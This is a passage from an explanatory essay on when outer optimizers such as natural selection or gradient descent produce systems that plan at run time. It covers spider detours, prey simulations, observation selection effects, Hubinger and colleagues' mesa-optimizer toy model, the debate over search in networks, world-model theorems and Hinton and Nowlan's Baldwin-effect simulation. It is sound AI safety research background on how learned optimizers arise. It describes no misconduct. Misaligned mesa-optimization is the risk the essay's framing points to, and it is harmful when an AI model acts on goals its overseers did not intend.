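An inherited visual routine could produce the same choice without planning. The spider might follow the walkway by eye from the prey to the ground, remember that spot and go there, without predicting where the other walkway led. Stems and branches present *Portia* with similar problems in the wild, so natural selection could have produced such a routine. Cross and colleagues call the ability innate, though they argue that innate behaviour can be flexible. They also cite experiments in which *Portia* took account of the danger posed by its prey and of whether a more direct path was available. The path-tracing routine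 would need additions to explain those results.

Biologists disagree about which explanation to assume by default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the choice should depend on what biologists already know about the animal. *Portia* hunts varied and scattered prey, and the brain area that jumping spiders use for learning and memory is unusually large for arachnids, so complex abilities would not be surprising. This makes planning more plausible in *Portia*, but the detour experiment still does not distinguish planning from a good inherited routine.

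### When planning helps simulated prey

Planning takes time and energy, so natural selection should favour it only where it improves survival enough to make up for both. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to look for such conditions. They started from the fact that vertebrates could see about a hundred times further after they moved from water onto land. *A short natural history of mental time travels* makes the same comparison and notes that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, which favours quick reactions over thought.

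In the simulations, a prey animal crossed a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator chased it, moving one and a half times as fast on average. The prey knew the map and how the predator tended to behave. A planning prey simulated possible sequences of moves by both animals, chose a move, and planned again after each turn. Mugan and MacIver varied how many future states it could simulate, from 1 to 5,000. Even with 5,000, it could look only about six moves ahead, while safety was at least 14 moves away.

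A habit-driven prey chose from a set of complete routes that had already led planning prey to safety, favouring those that had worked well. It followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

In open environments resembling mid-water, Mugan and MacIver let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often, and they also gained more from simulating more states. But at every visual range, prey that relied on habit survived about as often as prey that planned most deeply. The successful routes were nearly all alike because they kept to the edges of the grid, so prey lost little by repeating one.

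They then simulated land by adding obstacles that blocked both animals' view. The prey could now see across the whole grid unless an obstacle was in the way. They generated 20 environments at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy, from 0.0 for an empty grid to 0.9 for a crowded one.

| Clutter (entropy) | What successful prey did | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.0–0.3 | took similar, predictable routes | no significant difference |
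| Middle, 0.4–0.6 | varied their routes, hid and misled the predator | planning survived significantly more often |
| High, 0.7–0.9 | took similar, predictable routes | no significant difference |

At middle levels of clutter, patches of open ground alternated with cover, and the best move depended on where the predator had just gone. Planning's advantage also required the prey to see far. When Mugan and MacIver cut the prey's vision to between one and five cells in the environments with the most varied routes, planning did no better than habit did with full vision. On a measure of the gaps between obstacles, the environments where planning outperformed habit resembled savanna, while coral reefs and salt marshes resembled the more crowded grids, where planning made no significant difference.

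Even in savanna-like environments, the prey did not need to plan all the time. One version followed habits in poorly connected places and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones, where it had many ways to go. It survived about as often as prey that planned at every step. If planning uses energy, natural selection would favour planning only part of the time, and the human experiments also found part-time planning.

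The simulations are limited evidence about evolution because nothing in them reproduced or evolved, and the prey was given an accurate model of the predator. The habit-driven prey was also more rigid than most real animals, since it could not swerve when the predator approached. An animal could instead store a good response for each arrangement of prey and predator, and react at every step without predicting anything. But this grid has about 50,000 such arrangements, and the stored responses would suit only one layout of obstacles. The comparison therefore shows that the prey benefited from changing course as the chase developed, but not how much of that benefit required prediction.

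With those limits, the results suggest that planning helps when an animal can detect danger or opportunity early enough to think, when several different courses of action could succeed, and when the best one changes too quickly for a fixed sequence to work. These conditions may not be enough to produce planning. Mugan and MacIver note that many reptiles live on land and see well, yet the evidence that they plan is weaker than for mammals and birds. One explanation they offer is that planning needs a larger brain or the faster neural computation of a warm-blooded animal. They also note that jumping spiders and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, have far sharper vision than their relatives.

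### Why the human case says little about frequency

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines what evolution can show about the difficulty of producing intelligence. It compares a case where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it needs so much luck that it appears on only one planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilization that asks the question will find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions needed for anyone to make an observation limit what they can observe.

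The same applies to planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lineage of animals with brains evolves planning with probability 0.5 if planners arise often and 0.01 if they arise rarely. Before looking at any evidence, give the two hypotheses equal odds. Bayes' rule then says

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | often) / P(evidence | rarely)

Anyone who asks how often natural selection has produced planners belongs to a species that plans. Provided such a species exists somewhere under either hypothesis, the probability of finding that one's own species plans is therefore 1 under both. The odds stay at 1 to 1, and "often" is still 50% likely. If humans were instead a lineage picked at random, those probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.01, so the fact that humans plan would multiply the odds by 50 and make "often" about 98% likely.

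This answer follows from what Shulman and Bostrom call the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Under the rival *Self-Indication Assumption*, one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the frequent evolution of planners meant 50 times as many beings in our situation, this assumption would restore the factor of 50. Many people find its consequences hard to accept. One is that anyone who gives even a small probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The example below uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, which makes the conclusion depend more on evidence from other species.

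### What a second lineage adds

The selection effect mostly does not apply to evidence from other branches of the evolutionary tree, because humans could have existed whether or not crows or spiders planned. Shulman and Bostrom therefore examine *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. The human lineage split from the crow lineage about 300 million years ago and from the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since developed complex learning, memory and tool use.

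Suppose researchers pick one lineage in advance and find that it plans. If its planning evolved independently, the odds of "often" rise by a factor of 0.5/0.01 = 50, which makes "often" about 98% likely, a shift the human case could not produce.

The factor of 50 depends on the researchers having picked the lineage beforehand. If they had searched 20 independent lineages and reported only that at least one of them planned, the chance of that report would be almost 1 if planners arise often and about 0.18 if they arise rarely. The odds that planners arise often would then rise by a factor of only about 5.5. *Portia* became famous because its behaviour is remarkable, so it is more like a lineage found by searching than one picked at random.

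Shared ancestry can weaken the update much further. Perhaps planning is rare because it depends on some unlikely feature of the nervous system, but becomes fairly easy once that feature exists. Humans must have the feature, and a related lineage may have inherited it from the same ancestor. Let s be the probability that it did, if planners arise rarely. With the feature, the second lineage evolves planning with probability 0.5, and without it, with probability 0.01. Then

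P(second lineage plans | rarely) = 0.5s + 0.01(1 − s)

The corresponding probability if planners arise often stays at 0.5. The result depends heavily on s:

| Chance of a shared feature (s) | P(second lineage plans \| rarely) | Factor by which the odds rise | "Often" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 50 | 98% likely |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 4.6 | 82% likely |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 2.0 | 66% likely |
| 0.9 | 0.451 | 1.1 | 53% likely |
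| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 50% likely |

A second case loses most of its value as evidence if there is even a one-in-five chance that a shared feature explains both. Apes are so closely related to humans that their planning adds almost nothing to the human case. Rats may add little more. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* proposes that pausing to consider options arose in early mammals, so rats, apes and humans may all have inherited this ability from a common ancestor. Crows are better evidence, and octopuses and spiders are better still.

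But even distant relatives have much in common. Shulman and Bostrom point to eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but rely on proteins and regulatory genes already present in a common ancestor. Earl (2023), in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, argues that vertebrates and arthropods inherited working memory, which briefly holds information ready for use, from an ancestor that lived more than 600 million years ago. This is a hypothesis, and similar abilities could instead have evolved separately. If Earl is right, spiders and humans both inherited an ability that planning almost certainly requires. In slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman raises the related possibility that the common ancestor happened to have a brain architecture that was unusually easy to extend.

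The behavioural evidence is also uncertain. Suppose that a planner would always pass a detour test, and that a lineage without planning would have a 30% chance of passing because of a good inherited routine. The chance of a pass is then 65% if planners arise often and about 31% if they arise rarely. Even with no shared ancestry, a pass multiplies the odds that planners arise often by only about 2.1, which raises the probability from 50% to 68%. Better experiments on *Portia* could strengthen this evidence by reducing the chance that an inherited routine passes.

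Shulman and Bostrom conclude that convergent evolution is evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to brains like those of crows and elephants was not extremely difficult. It cannot show how much luck the first nervous systems required, since they evolved only once. It also cannot show whether a further unlikely step separates such animals from humans, but this matters less for planning, which doesn't require human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think the convergent cases are still significant evidence about AI if most of the relevant innovations came after the first nervous systems.

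## When an outer optimizer gains by leaving optimization to run time

Humans, and perhaps a few other species, show that an outer optimizer can produce planners, but not under what conditions it will. Applying the precedent to neural networks requires an explanation of what an outer optimizer gains from a system that plans, and that explanation must fit gradient descent as well as natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues' explanation is that when situations vary enough, preparing a response to each one takes more work than building a system that can work out responses as needed.

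### Dividing the work

Like DragonGod, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. If only one policy in 1,024 performs well enough, finding it takes ten halvings of the set of candidates, or 10 bits. They hypothesize that guaranteeing any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. The outer optimizer can supply those bits by tuning the system's responses in advance, or the system can supply them at run time by choosing among actions.

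Suppose the system faces N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. The outer optimizer has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits the system supplies at run time, and f(x) the number of bits the outer optimizer must spend to build that ability. This leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning. Because the situations have nothing in common, the outer optimizer must divide the tuning among them, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The system meets one situation at a time and can apply all x of its own bits to it. The total for each situation is therefore

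(P − f(x))/N + x

and the best amount of run-time optimization is

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], where f(x) cannot exceed P

As N grows, the first term shrinks while the second stays the same. Raising x by one bit takes about f′(x) bits of tuning, which could instead have given each situation f′(x)/N bits. The outer optimizer therefore gains by improving the planner until f′(x) = N, so a greater variety of situations justifies putting more tuning into the planner.

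Suppose, with invented numbers, that P = 1,000, f(0) = 0, and f(x) = 100 + x² for any x above 0. Having a planner at all takes 100 bits, and the x² term means that each further bit of x takes more bits than the last. The best planner then has x = N/2 and gives each situation 900/N + N/4 bits. Without a planner, each situation gets 1,000/N bits.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x for a planner | Bits per situation with that planner | Bits per situation without a planner |
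|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 32.5 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 16.7 |

The two methods tie at N = 20. At N = 60, building the best planner uses the whole budget, so adding more variety cannot produce a better planner.

A planner is worth building if N times x exceeds f(x) for some x with f(x) no greater than P. P does not otherwise affect the comparison, because P/N appears in both totals and cancels. So in this model, a large training budget is not in itself a reason to leave all the optimization to training.

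Thinking takes time, so run-time optimization may be worth less than it is in the model. If the delay halves the value of each run-time bit, the planner's total becomes (900 − x²)/N + x/2. The best x falls to N/4, and the two methods tie at N = 40, with 25 bits each. If the delay cuts each bit to a tenth of its original value, they tie at N = 200. A robot that must act within a fraction of a second may therefore need to face many more different situations to justify planning than a system that can take an hour.

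Hubinger and colleagues apply the model to living things. Natural selection has to spread its optimization over a very wide range of circumstances, so the policies it builds directly, such as those of plants, must be simple. Animals with nervous systems can also optimize using information about their current circumstances. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey loosely fit this pattern, since planning beat habit only in grids where the successful routes varied.

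Hubinger and colleagues thought that for most machine learning systems of 2019, it was better to optimize during training than at run time, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, and the best programs for them used search algorithms that engineers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained by reward to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers can check this prediction in later chess networks.

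### Shared structure and the cost of a planner

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the situations share no structure, although real situations usually do. If the 40 situations in the example fall into 10 groups, and a single response works for every situation in a group, the outer optimizer divides its tuning ways among 10 responses instead of 40. The planner then gets 92.5 bits, compared with 100 for the system that doesn't plan. The result depends on how many different responses the system needs, which can be few even when there are many situations. Tic-tac-toe has thousands of positions, but a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

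Researchers in *generalized planning* look for one policy that solves every task in a domain, regardless of the task's objects, starting state or goal. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) cites Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, as a domain where a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible to learn. In such domains, researchers instead train programs to guide a search.

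A policy can also combine fixed rules with run-time search. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), most of a policy's rules must work for every object they might pick out, so the program can follow them without searching. For a "choose" rule, only one candidate has to work, so the program tries them in turn and backtracks when one fails. The program solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than the planners LAMA, BFWS and Levitron did, and most of them took less than a second. The program's designers wrote the search procedure, so the results help show where run-time search is useful, but they don't show whether training would produce it.

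Another assumption is that building a planner takes the same amount of tuning whatever the value of N. Hubinger and colleagues argue that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same whatever it is applied to, though they concede that the amount of tuning will not be completely independent of the environment. But a planner also has to predict what its actions will do, and different situations may work in different ways. Suppose that in the example the planner needs 5 bits of tuning per situation to learn how actions work there. Its total then falls by 5 at every N, so its lead at N = 40 is only 27.5 to 25, and the tie moves from N = 20 to about 32. If the same physical laws or rules of play apply in every situation, the planner can learn them once, and the original assumption is more reasonable.

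The model also leaves out situations that never occur in training. The outer optimizer cannot tune a response to these, so planning has a larger advantage than the formula suggests, provided the planner's predictions still hold there.

### Short programs and fixed computing budgets

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a planner is a compressed policy. The outer optimizer can store a procedure for finding the right response instead of storing the response to every input. In their example, a system must produce a path through one long maze. If the path passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each, recording every turn takes 1,000 bits, while a program that can search any maze stays the same length however long the maze is. An outer optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even though it trained the system on only one maze.

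Unlike the toy model, this argument does not require many situations. It works best when situations differ in detail but share high-level features, as chess positions do. If an image classifier has to learn random labels, there is no general procedure to find, and compression is unlikely to help.

The argument also requires gradient descent to favour short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why it might. Developers sometimes penalize large parameters or make parts of a network share parameters, a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently, and experiments suggest that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. In biology, a small genome has to specify a large brain, which may add pressure towards compression that networks currently lack.

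Ivan Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that a short program can make poor use of limited computation, because description length doesn't measure how long a program runs. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which could take longer than the age of the universe for a modest list. Human programmers favour short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this leads people to expect search in trained networks too.

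Gradient descent works under different limits. Vendrov's example is a network that can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and has 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training optimizes the parameters to give the best approximate answers within these limits. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better set of learned responses, even if the search is easier to describe.

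Vendrov added that the usual training penalties favour a small sum of squared parameters, not a short program. One reader replied that the two might be closely related, because networks with fewer independent features appear to occupy larger regions of parameter space, which should make them easier to find in training. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two pressures would matter a great deal to his argument. He also doubted that trained networks are very compressible. His impression in 2022, based on experience, was that developers could shrink a model like GPT-3 about twofold before its performance dropped sharply.

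Hubinger and colleagues had already allowed for part of this objection. They expected a penalty on description length to favour planners, and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The two sides mostly agree about the direction of each pressure but disagree about which is stronger. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to favour planners, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search.

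Vendrov accepts that gradient descent might still produce search in a domain such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut takes less computation. If search takes no more computation than the alternatives, even a weak bias toward simple programs could be enough to favor it. His objection therefore weakens the case for planning as a general tendency, but not for planning on particular tasks.

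### What counts as search

In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth replied that critics were imagining an inefficient kind of search, in which a system generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. People rarely plan this way. Someone with a full calendar who needs to buy groceries starts by looking for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they choose a free hour right before they go home. Each constraint rules out many plans without the person having to imagine any of them in detail.

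Wentworth calls a process *general-purpose search* if it can take any problem from a wide class and return a plan that solves it. It needs heuristics to work efficiently, and he argues that these can be general too. One way to find a heuristic is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze without walls, for instance, the shortest route is a straight line, so a solver can first explore paths that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. The same guide works for many starting points and exits. Wentworth thinks heuristics often depend on the environment but not on the particular goal, so one search process can reuse them for different goals.

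A search process can also call itself to solve smaller problems of the same kind. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A single process that accepts any goal can handle all these smaller problems, and describing it takes less space than describing a separate solver for each. Wentworth therefore expects training on varied problems to favour such a process, if the network can represent one. A reader added that real agents regularly face new problems, and that if failure is fatal, selection will favour general methods directly, whatever their length. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

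The reply changed Vendrov's view substantially. He called general methods of producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard algorithm that uses heuristics to decide which paths to explore. But he thought self-calling search would be favoured only in recurrent networks, which run the same parameters repeatedly, not in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. He still rejected the argument from compression.

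The dispute is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He gives Gauss-Jordan elimination, a direct method of solving systems of equations, as an example of optimization that evaluates no candidates. Wentworth counts a process as search if it can solve a wide range of problems, however few candidates it considers. One reader objected that this would include anything that solves problems, even a table of stored answers, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. Another reader preferred to reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if a skilled thinker sometimes needs only one. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that nobody has yet clearly said what search is or which algorithms neural networks are likely to learn.

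People classify actual systems differently depending on how they define search. Vendrov doubted that AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves in board games, searches when it runs by itself. A reader with a broader definition thought it was probably the clearest example of search among the systems of the time.

Neither definition quite fits runtime planning. A runtime planner need not evaluate many candidates, and a general problem solver that never compares predicted consequences is not a runtime planner, even if it meets Wentworth's definition. Vendrov's argument about the computation required is strongest against exhaustive search. It is weaker against a system that compares a few promising options, because doing so may use little of the available computation.

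### Whether training can reach a planner

The toy model assumes the outer optimizer finds the best value of x. Gradient descent instead moves through the space of possible networks in small steps, and natural selection also works mostly by small changes. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system *reachable* if the outer optimizer can get to it by a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. A planner might perform very well but be unreachable because all the nearby systems perform badly.

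In the earlier example with N = 40, a system without a planner gets 25 bits per situation, and one with the best planner gets 32.5. But the first bit of run-time optimization adds a fixed overhead of 100, so the total falls to about 23.5 and does not return to 25 until x reaches about 2.7. An optimizer that raises x gradually and accepts only improvements would therefore stay at x = 0. Without the overhead, the first bit would raise the total to about 26, and the optimizer could continue from there.

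Before a network can optimize at run time, it might need several parts that are useless on their own. A way of comparing predicted outcomes, for example, doesn't help until the network can predict them. Hubinger and colleagues think a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all, so it matters how well training can escape dead ends.

The essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, shares Millidge's view that search needs repetition, and argues that gradient descent is unlikely to build that repetition. A computer program can repeat an evaluation with a loop, but a standard transformer uses each parameter at only one stage of a forward pass. To evaluate candidates one after another, the transformer needs a separate copy of the evaluation at each stage,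 and it is not evident why gradient descent would build these copies together. The copies would also cancel much of the saving that the compression argument relies on.

Each step of gradient descent changes all the parameters together, not one at a time as the essay describes. But each parameter moves in the direction that reduces error given the current values of the others, so training gets little guidance towards changes that help only in combination. The essay's writer had abandoned the draft after finding research that seemed to refute it, in which simplified one-layer transformers learned a variant of gradient descent. The writer later decided that this result came from a very particular kind of problem and did not refute the general argument.

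The difficulty is smaller if the network does not have to compare options in sequence. A layer can process several candidates in parallel, and a shallow planner needs few stages. Recurrent networks can repeat the same evaluation step many times. Some of a planner's parts can also be useful before the whole planner works. A network trained to predict text or images gains from a model of the world before it chooses anything, and later training could then connect its predictions to its choices. The human volunteers in Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' game passed through a similar stage, when they could anticipate what would follow a choice but did not yet use that knowledge to choose.

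### What capable agents must encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely an action is to open a door. The experimenter tells the agent to try the action 100 times, but first to commit to either "at most k" successes or "more than k". The agent meets its goal if the result matches its commitment. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k reaches about 30. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, without asking the agent for it. Repeating the test for every state,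 action and result gives a complete model.

Let n be the greatest number of subgoals in any of the goals, and let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a true probability p, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p = 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 with 101 subgoals and at most 0.01 with 10,001. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not encode one. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the true probabilities are.

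The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle longer goals.

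Richens and colleagues suggest that the result could explain how abilities such as planning arose in nature. An animal that has to choose correctly between two long courses of action without practice, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, needs a model of the world. Natural selection could then favour such a model even without special conditions such as complicated social lives.

But an agent may have a model it could plan with and not use it to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal and history in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, because an experimenter could recover the probabilities from the table, but the agent would not be predicting anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt,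 on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and treats each test as a bet between two outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, an agent that falls 5% short of the best success rate can bet on the less likely one at most 7.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the agent's memory when it cannot see everything. If two histories call for opposite bets and the agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent must bet badly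 after at least one of them.

The knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on its tasks. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face. They see only their own past observations and actions, so their memory must hold whatever they know about the world they are in.

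Real agents may satisfy the original condition only for goals of limited length. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent always responds the same way to the same state and goal, as many do, then for any limit below 100%, some sufficiently long goal will push its relative failure rate above that limit. The paper therefore examines one action and one result at a time. If the agent performs well on goals that depend on that result, its choices yield an accurate estimate of the result's probability, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. An agent can thus have a good model of the few steps on which its success depends and a poor model of everything else.

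These theorems matter to the toy model because f(x), the optimization needed to produce a planner, includes the optimization needed for it to learn to predict. If varied multi-step tasks force a network to encode how its environment works anyway, the outer optimizer has already done part of that work, and a planner would be easier to reach. How much easier depends on how the network stores the information, because it may encode its environment in thousands of separate responses that no later computation can use for prediction.

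## Simulated evolution and meta-reinforcement learning: outer loops that produced learners

An outer optimizer may benefit from leaving some optimization to run time, but it may still fail to produce a system that can optimize at run time. Researchers can test this by running an outer optimizer on a computer and examining what it produces. Two well-known experiments, published in 1987 and 2016, produced *runtime learners*, systems that keep improving with experience after the outer optimizer has shaped them. A runtime learner does not necessarily plan. For example, an animal can learn which lever delivers food by trying levers at random and sticking with the one that works, without predicting the result of any press.

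Machine-learning researchers call the slow process in such experiments the *outer loop*, and the learning within one lifetime or task the *inner loop*. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes humans similarly, as fast learners produced by evolution, a much slower process.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A 1 gene puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? installs a switch that the organism can open or close during its life. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible networks improves an organism's chances of reproducing. A network with 19 connections right is no better than one with all 20 wrong. For simplicity, this description assumes that the good network has every connection, so 1 is always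 the correct gene and 0 always the wrong one.

The organisms learn by simple random search. On each trial, an organism sets all its switches at random. If this produces the good network, it keeps those settings. Otherwise it tries again, with no memory of earlier trials. Hinton and Nowlan assume that it can recognize the good network when it finds it.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, rebuilt the simulation and gives its details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets up to 1,000 trials. At the start, every gene has a 50% chance of being ? and a 25% chance each of being 1 or 0. An organism's fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, is

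F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

Here i is the number of the trial on which the organism finds the good network, or 1,000 if it never does. Fitness therefore runs from 1 to 20. A single 0 makes success impossible. An organism with no 0s and q switches succeeds on any one trial with probability 1/2^q, which gives these results:

| Number of ?s (all other genes correct) | Chance of success within 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
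|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 2 | almost 100% | 19.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

Without the ? gene, selection never produced the good network. It could not favor any organism until one with all 20 correct genes appeared by chance, and even then, mating with an ordinary partner would probably have broken up the combination.

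With learning, selection succeeded quickly. In the first generation, only about 3 organisms in 1,000 had no 0s. These typically had about 13 ?s, so each had roughly an 11% chance of finding the good network in its lifetime. An organism that found it early could expect nearly 20 times as many offspring as the others, so its genes spread. According to Houghton's summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), the 0s had disappeared by about generation 20, leaving about 55% 1s and 45% ?s.

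Selection had produced organisms that search during their lives. It had also raised the share of 1s in the genome from 25% to 55%, and each additional 1 was a part of the answer that an organism inherited and did not have to search for.

But Hinton and Nowlan built in the ability to search, rather than leaving it to evolve. They supplied the switches, the random trials and the recognition of success, and half of all genes were ?s from the beginning. Selection determined only which connections were fixed and which were left open. The organisms also did not plan, because they had to try a setting to discover whether it worked.

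### The Baldwin effect

Biologists call this interaction the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Learning makes a complicated trait easier to evolve, and the genome may later specify directly what organisms once had to learn. Offspring inherit their parents' ?s but not the settings their parents learned, so they have to find those settings again. But learning lets selection favour a genome that is only partly right. An organism with 12 correct genes and 8 ?s usually finds the good network, and one with 13 correct genes and 7 ?s usually finds it sooner. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

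According to *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), the Baldwin effect had a poor reputation before 1987 because it resembled the discredited theory that organisms inherit their parents' acquired traits, and because nobody had shown how ordinary selection could produce it. Later simulations used less artificial conditions. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) put organisms in a simulated world where natural selection was the only feedback, and found that populations that both learned and evolved survived better than populations that did only one.

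Learning saved Hinton and Nowlan's population time and energy because a trial takes far less of both than producing a new organism. It did not reduce the number of combinations the population had to try. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, about a fiftieth of the number of possible networks, but with up to 1,000 trials each, they could have made as many as 20 million attempts.

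Cooperation can also reward a partly correct genome, as Houghton showed in a similar simulation without learning. He put 1,024 organisms without ?s into random groups of four, and counted a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s rose rapidly to 16 and then slowly towards 20. So run-time search is one of several possible solutions when a problem is too hard for an outer optimizer to solve in one leap. Hinton and Nowlan also concede that the Baldwin effect matters little if evolution can already reach a trait by gradual improvements.

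### Why some question marks persisted

Selection did not remove all the ?s. Hinton and Nowlan say this is because selection was weak by the end, since an organism with only a few switches sets them correctly within a few trials. In the table, going from two ?s to none raises expected fitness by less than half a percent.

This explanation works for the last few ?s, but not for the 45% that remained in the original simulation. At that share, a typical organism has nine ?s and an expected fitness of 11.6. Replacing one ? with a 1 raises this to 15.2, a gain of about 31%, which should easily be large enough for selection to act on. When Harvey ran the simulation himself, 20 times for 500 generations each, the final share of ?s was between 6% and 20%. He could not explain the 45%, but suggested that it might come from a quirk of the original program or an imprecisely drawn graph.

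Harvey found another reason why some ?s remain. The first organism to succeed has so many descendants that, within about ten generations, at least half of the population's genes typically come from it. Its ?s spread along with its 1s, whether or not they are useful, an effect geneticists call *hitch-hiking*. After that, the organisms are nearly equal in fitness, and chance decides which of their genes become more common. This process, called *genetic drift*, can eliminate the last 1 at a position as easily as the last ?. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one position ended up with a ? in every organism. The runtime learning that survived at those positions was therefore partly an accident, and it persisted because it barely reduced the organisms' fitness.

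### When the answer keeps changing

So far the good network has been the same in every generation. Hinton and Nowlan point out that the usual argument for learning is instead that organisms cannot inherit the right response to something unpredictable.

A variant of their simulation would show the difference. Suppose ten of the 20 correct settings never change, while the other ten change at random in every generation. An organism that inherits the ten stable settings and has ?s everywhere else has the same expected fitness as before, 7.9. If it inherits a fixed setting for one of the changing positions, that setting is wrong half the time, and the organism's expected fitness falls to about 6.3. If it inherits fixed settings for all ten, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, and its expected fitness is barely above 1. Selection would favour inheriting the stable settings and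 learning the others, for as long as those others kept changing.

### Networks that keep learning with their parameters frozen

Researchers applied the same principle to neural networks in 2016. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, the outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters to earn more reward. Each episode gives the network a new task from a family of related ones. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it receives its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers freeze the parameters, so the network can adapt to a new task only by changing its internal state.

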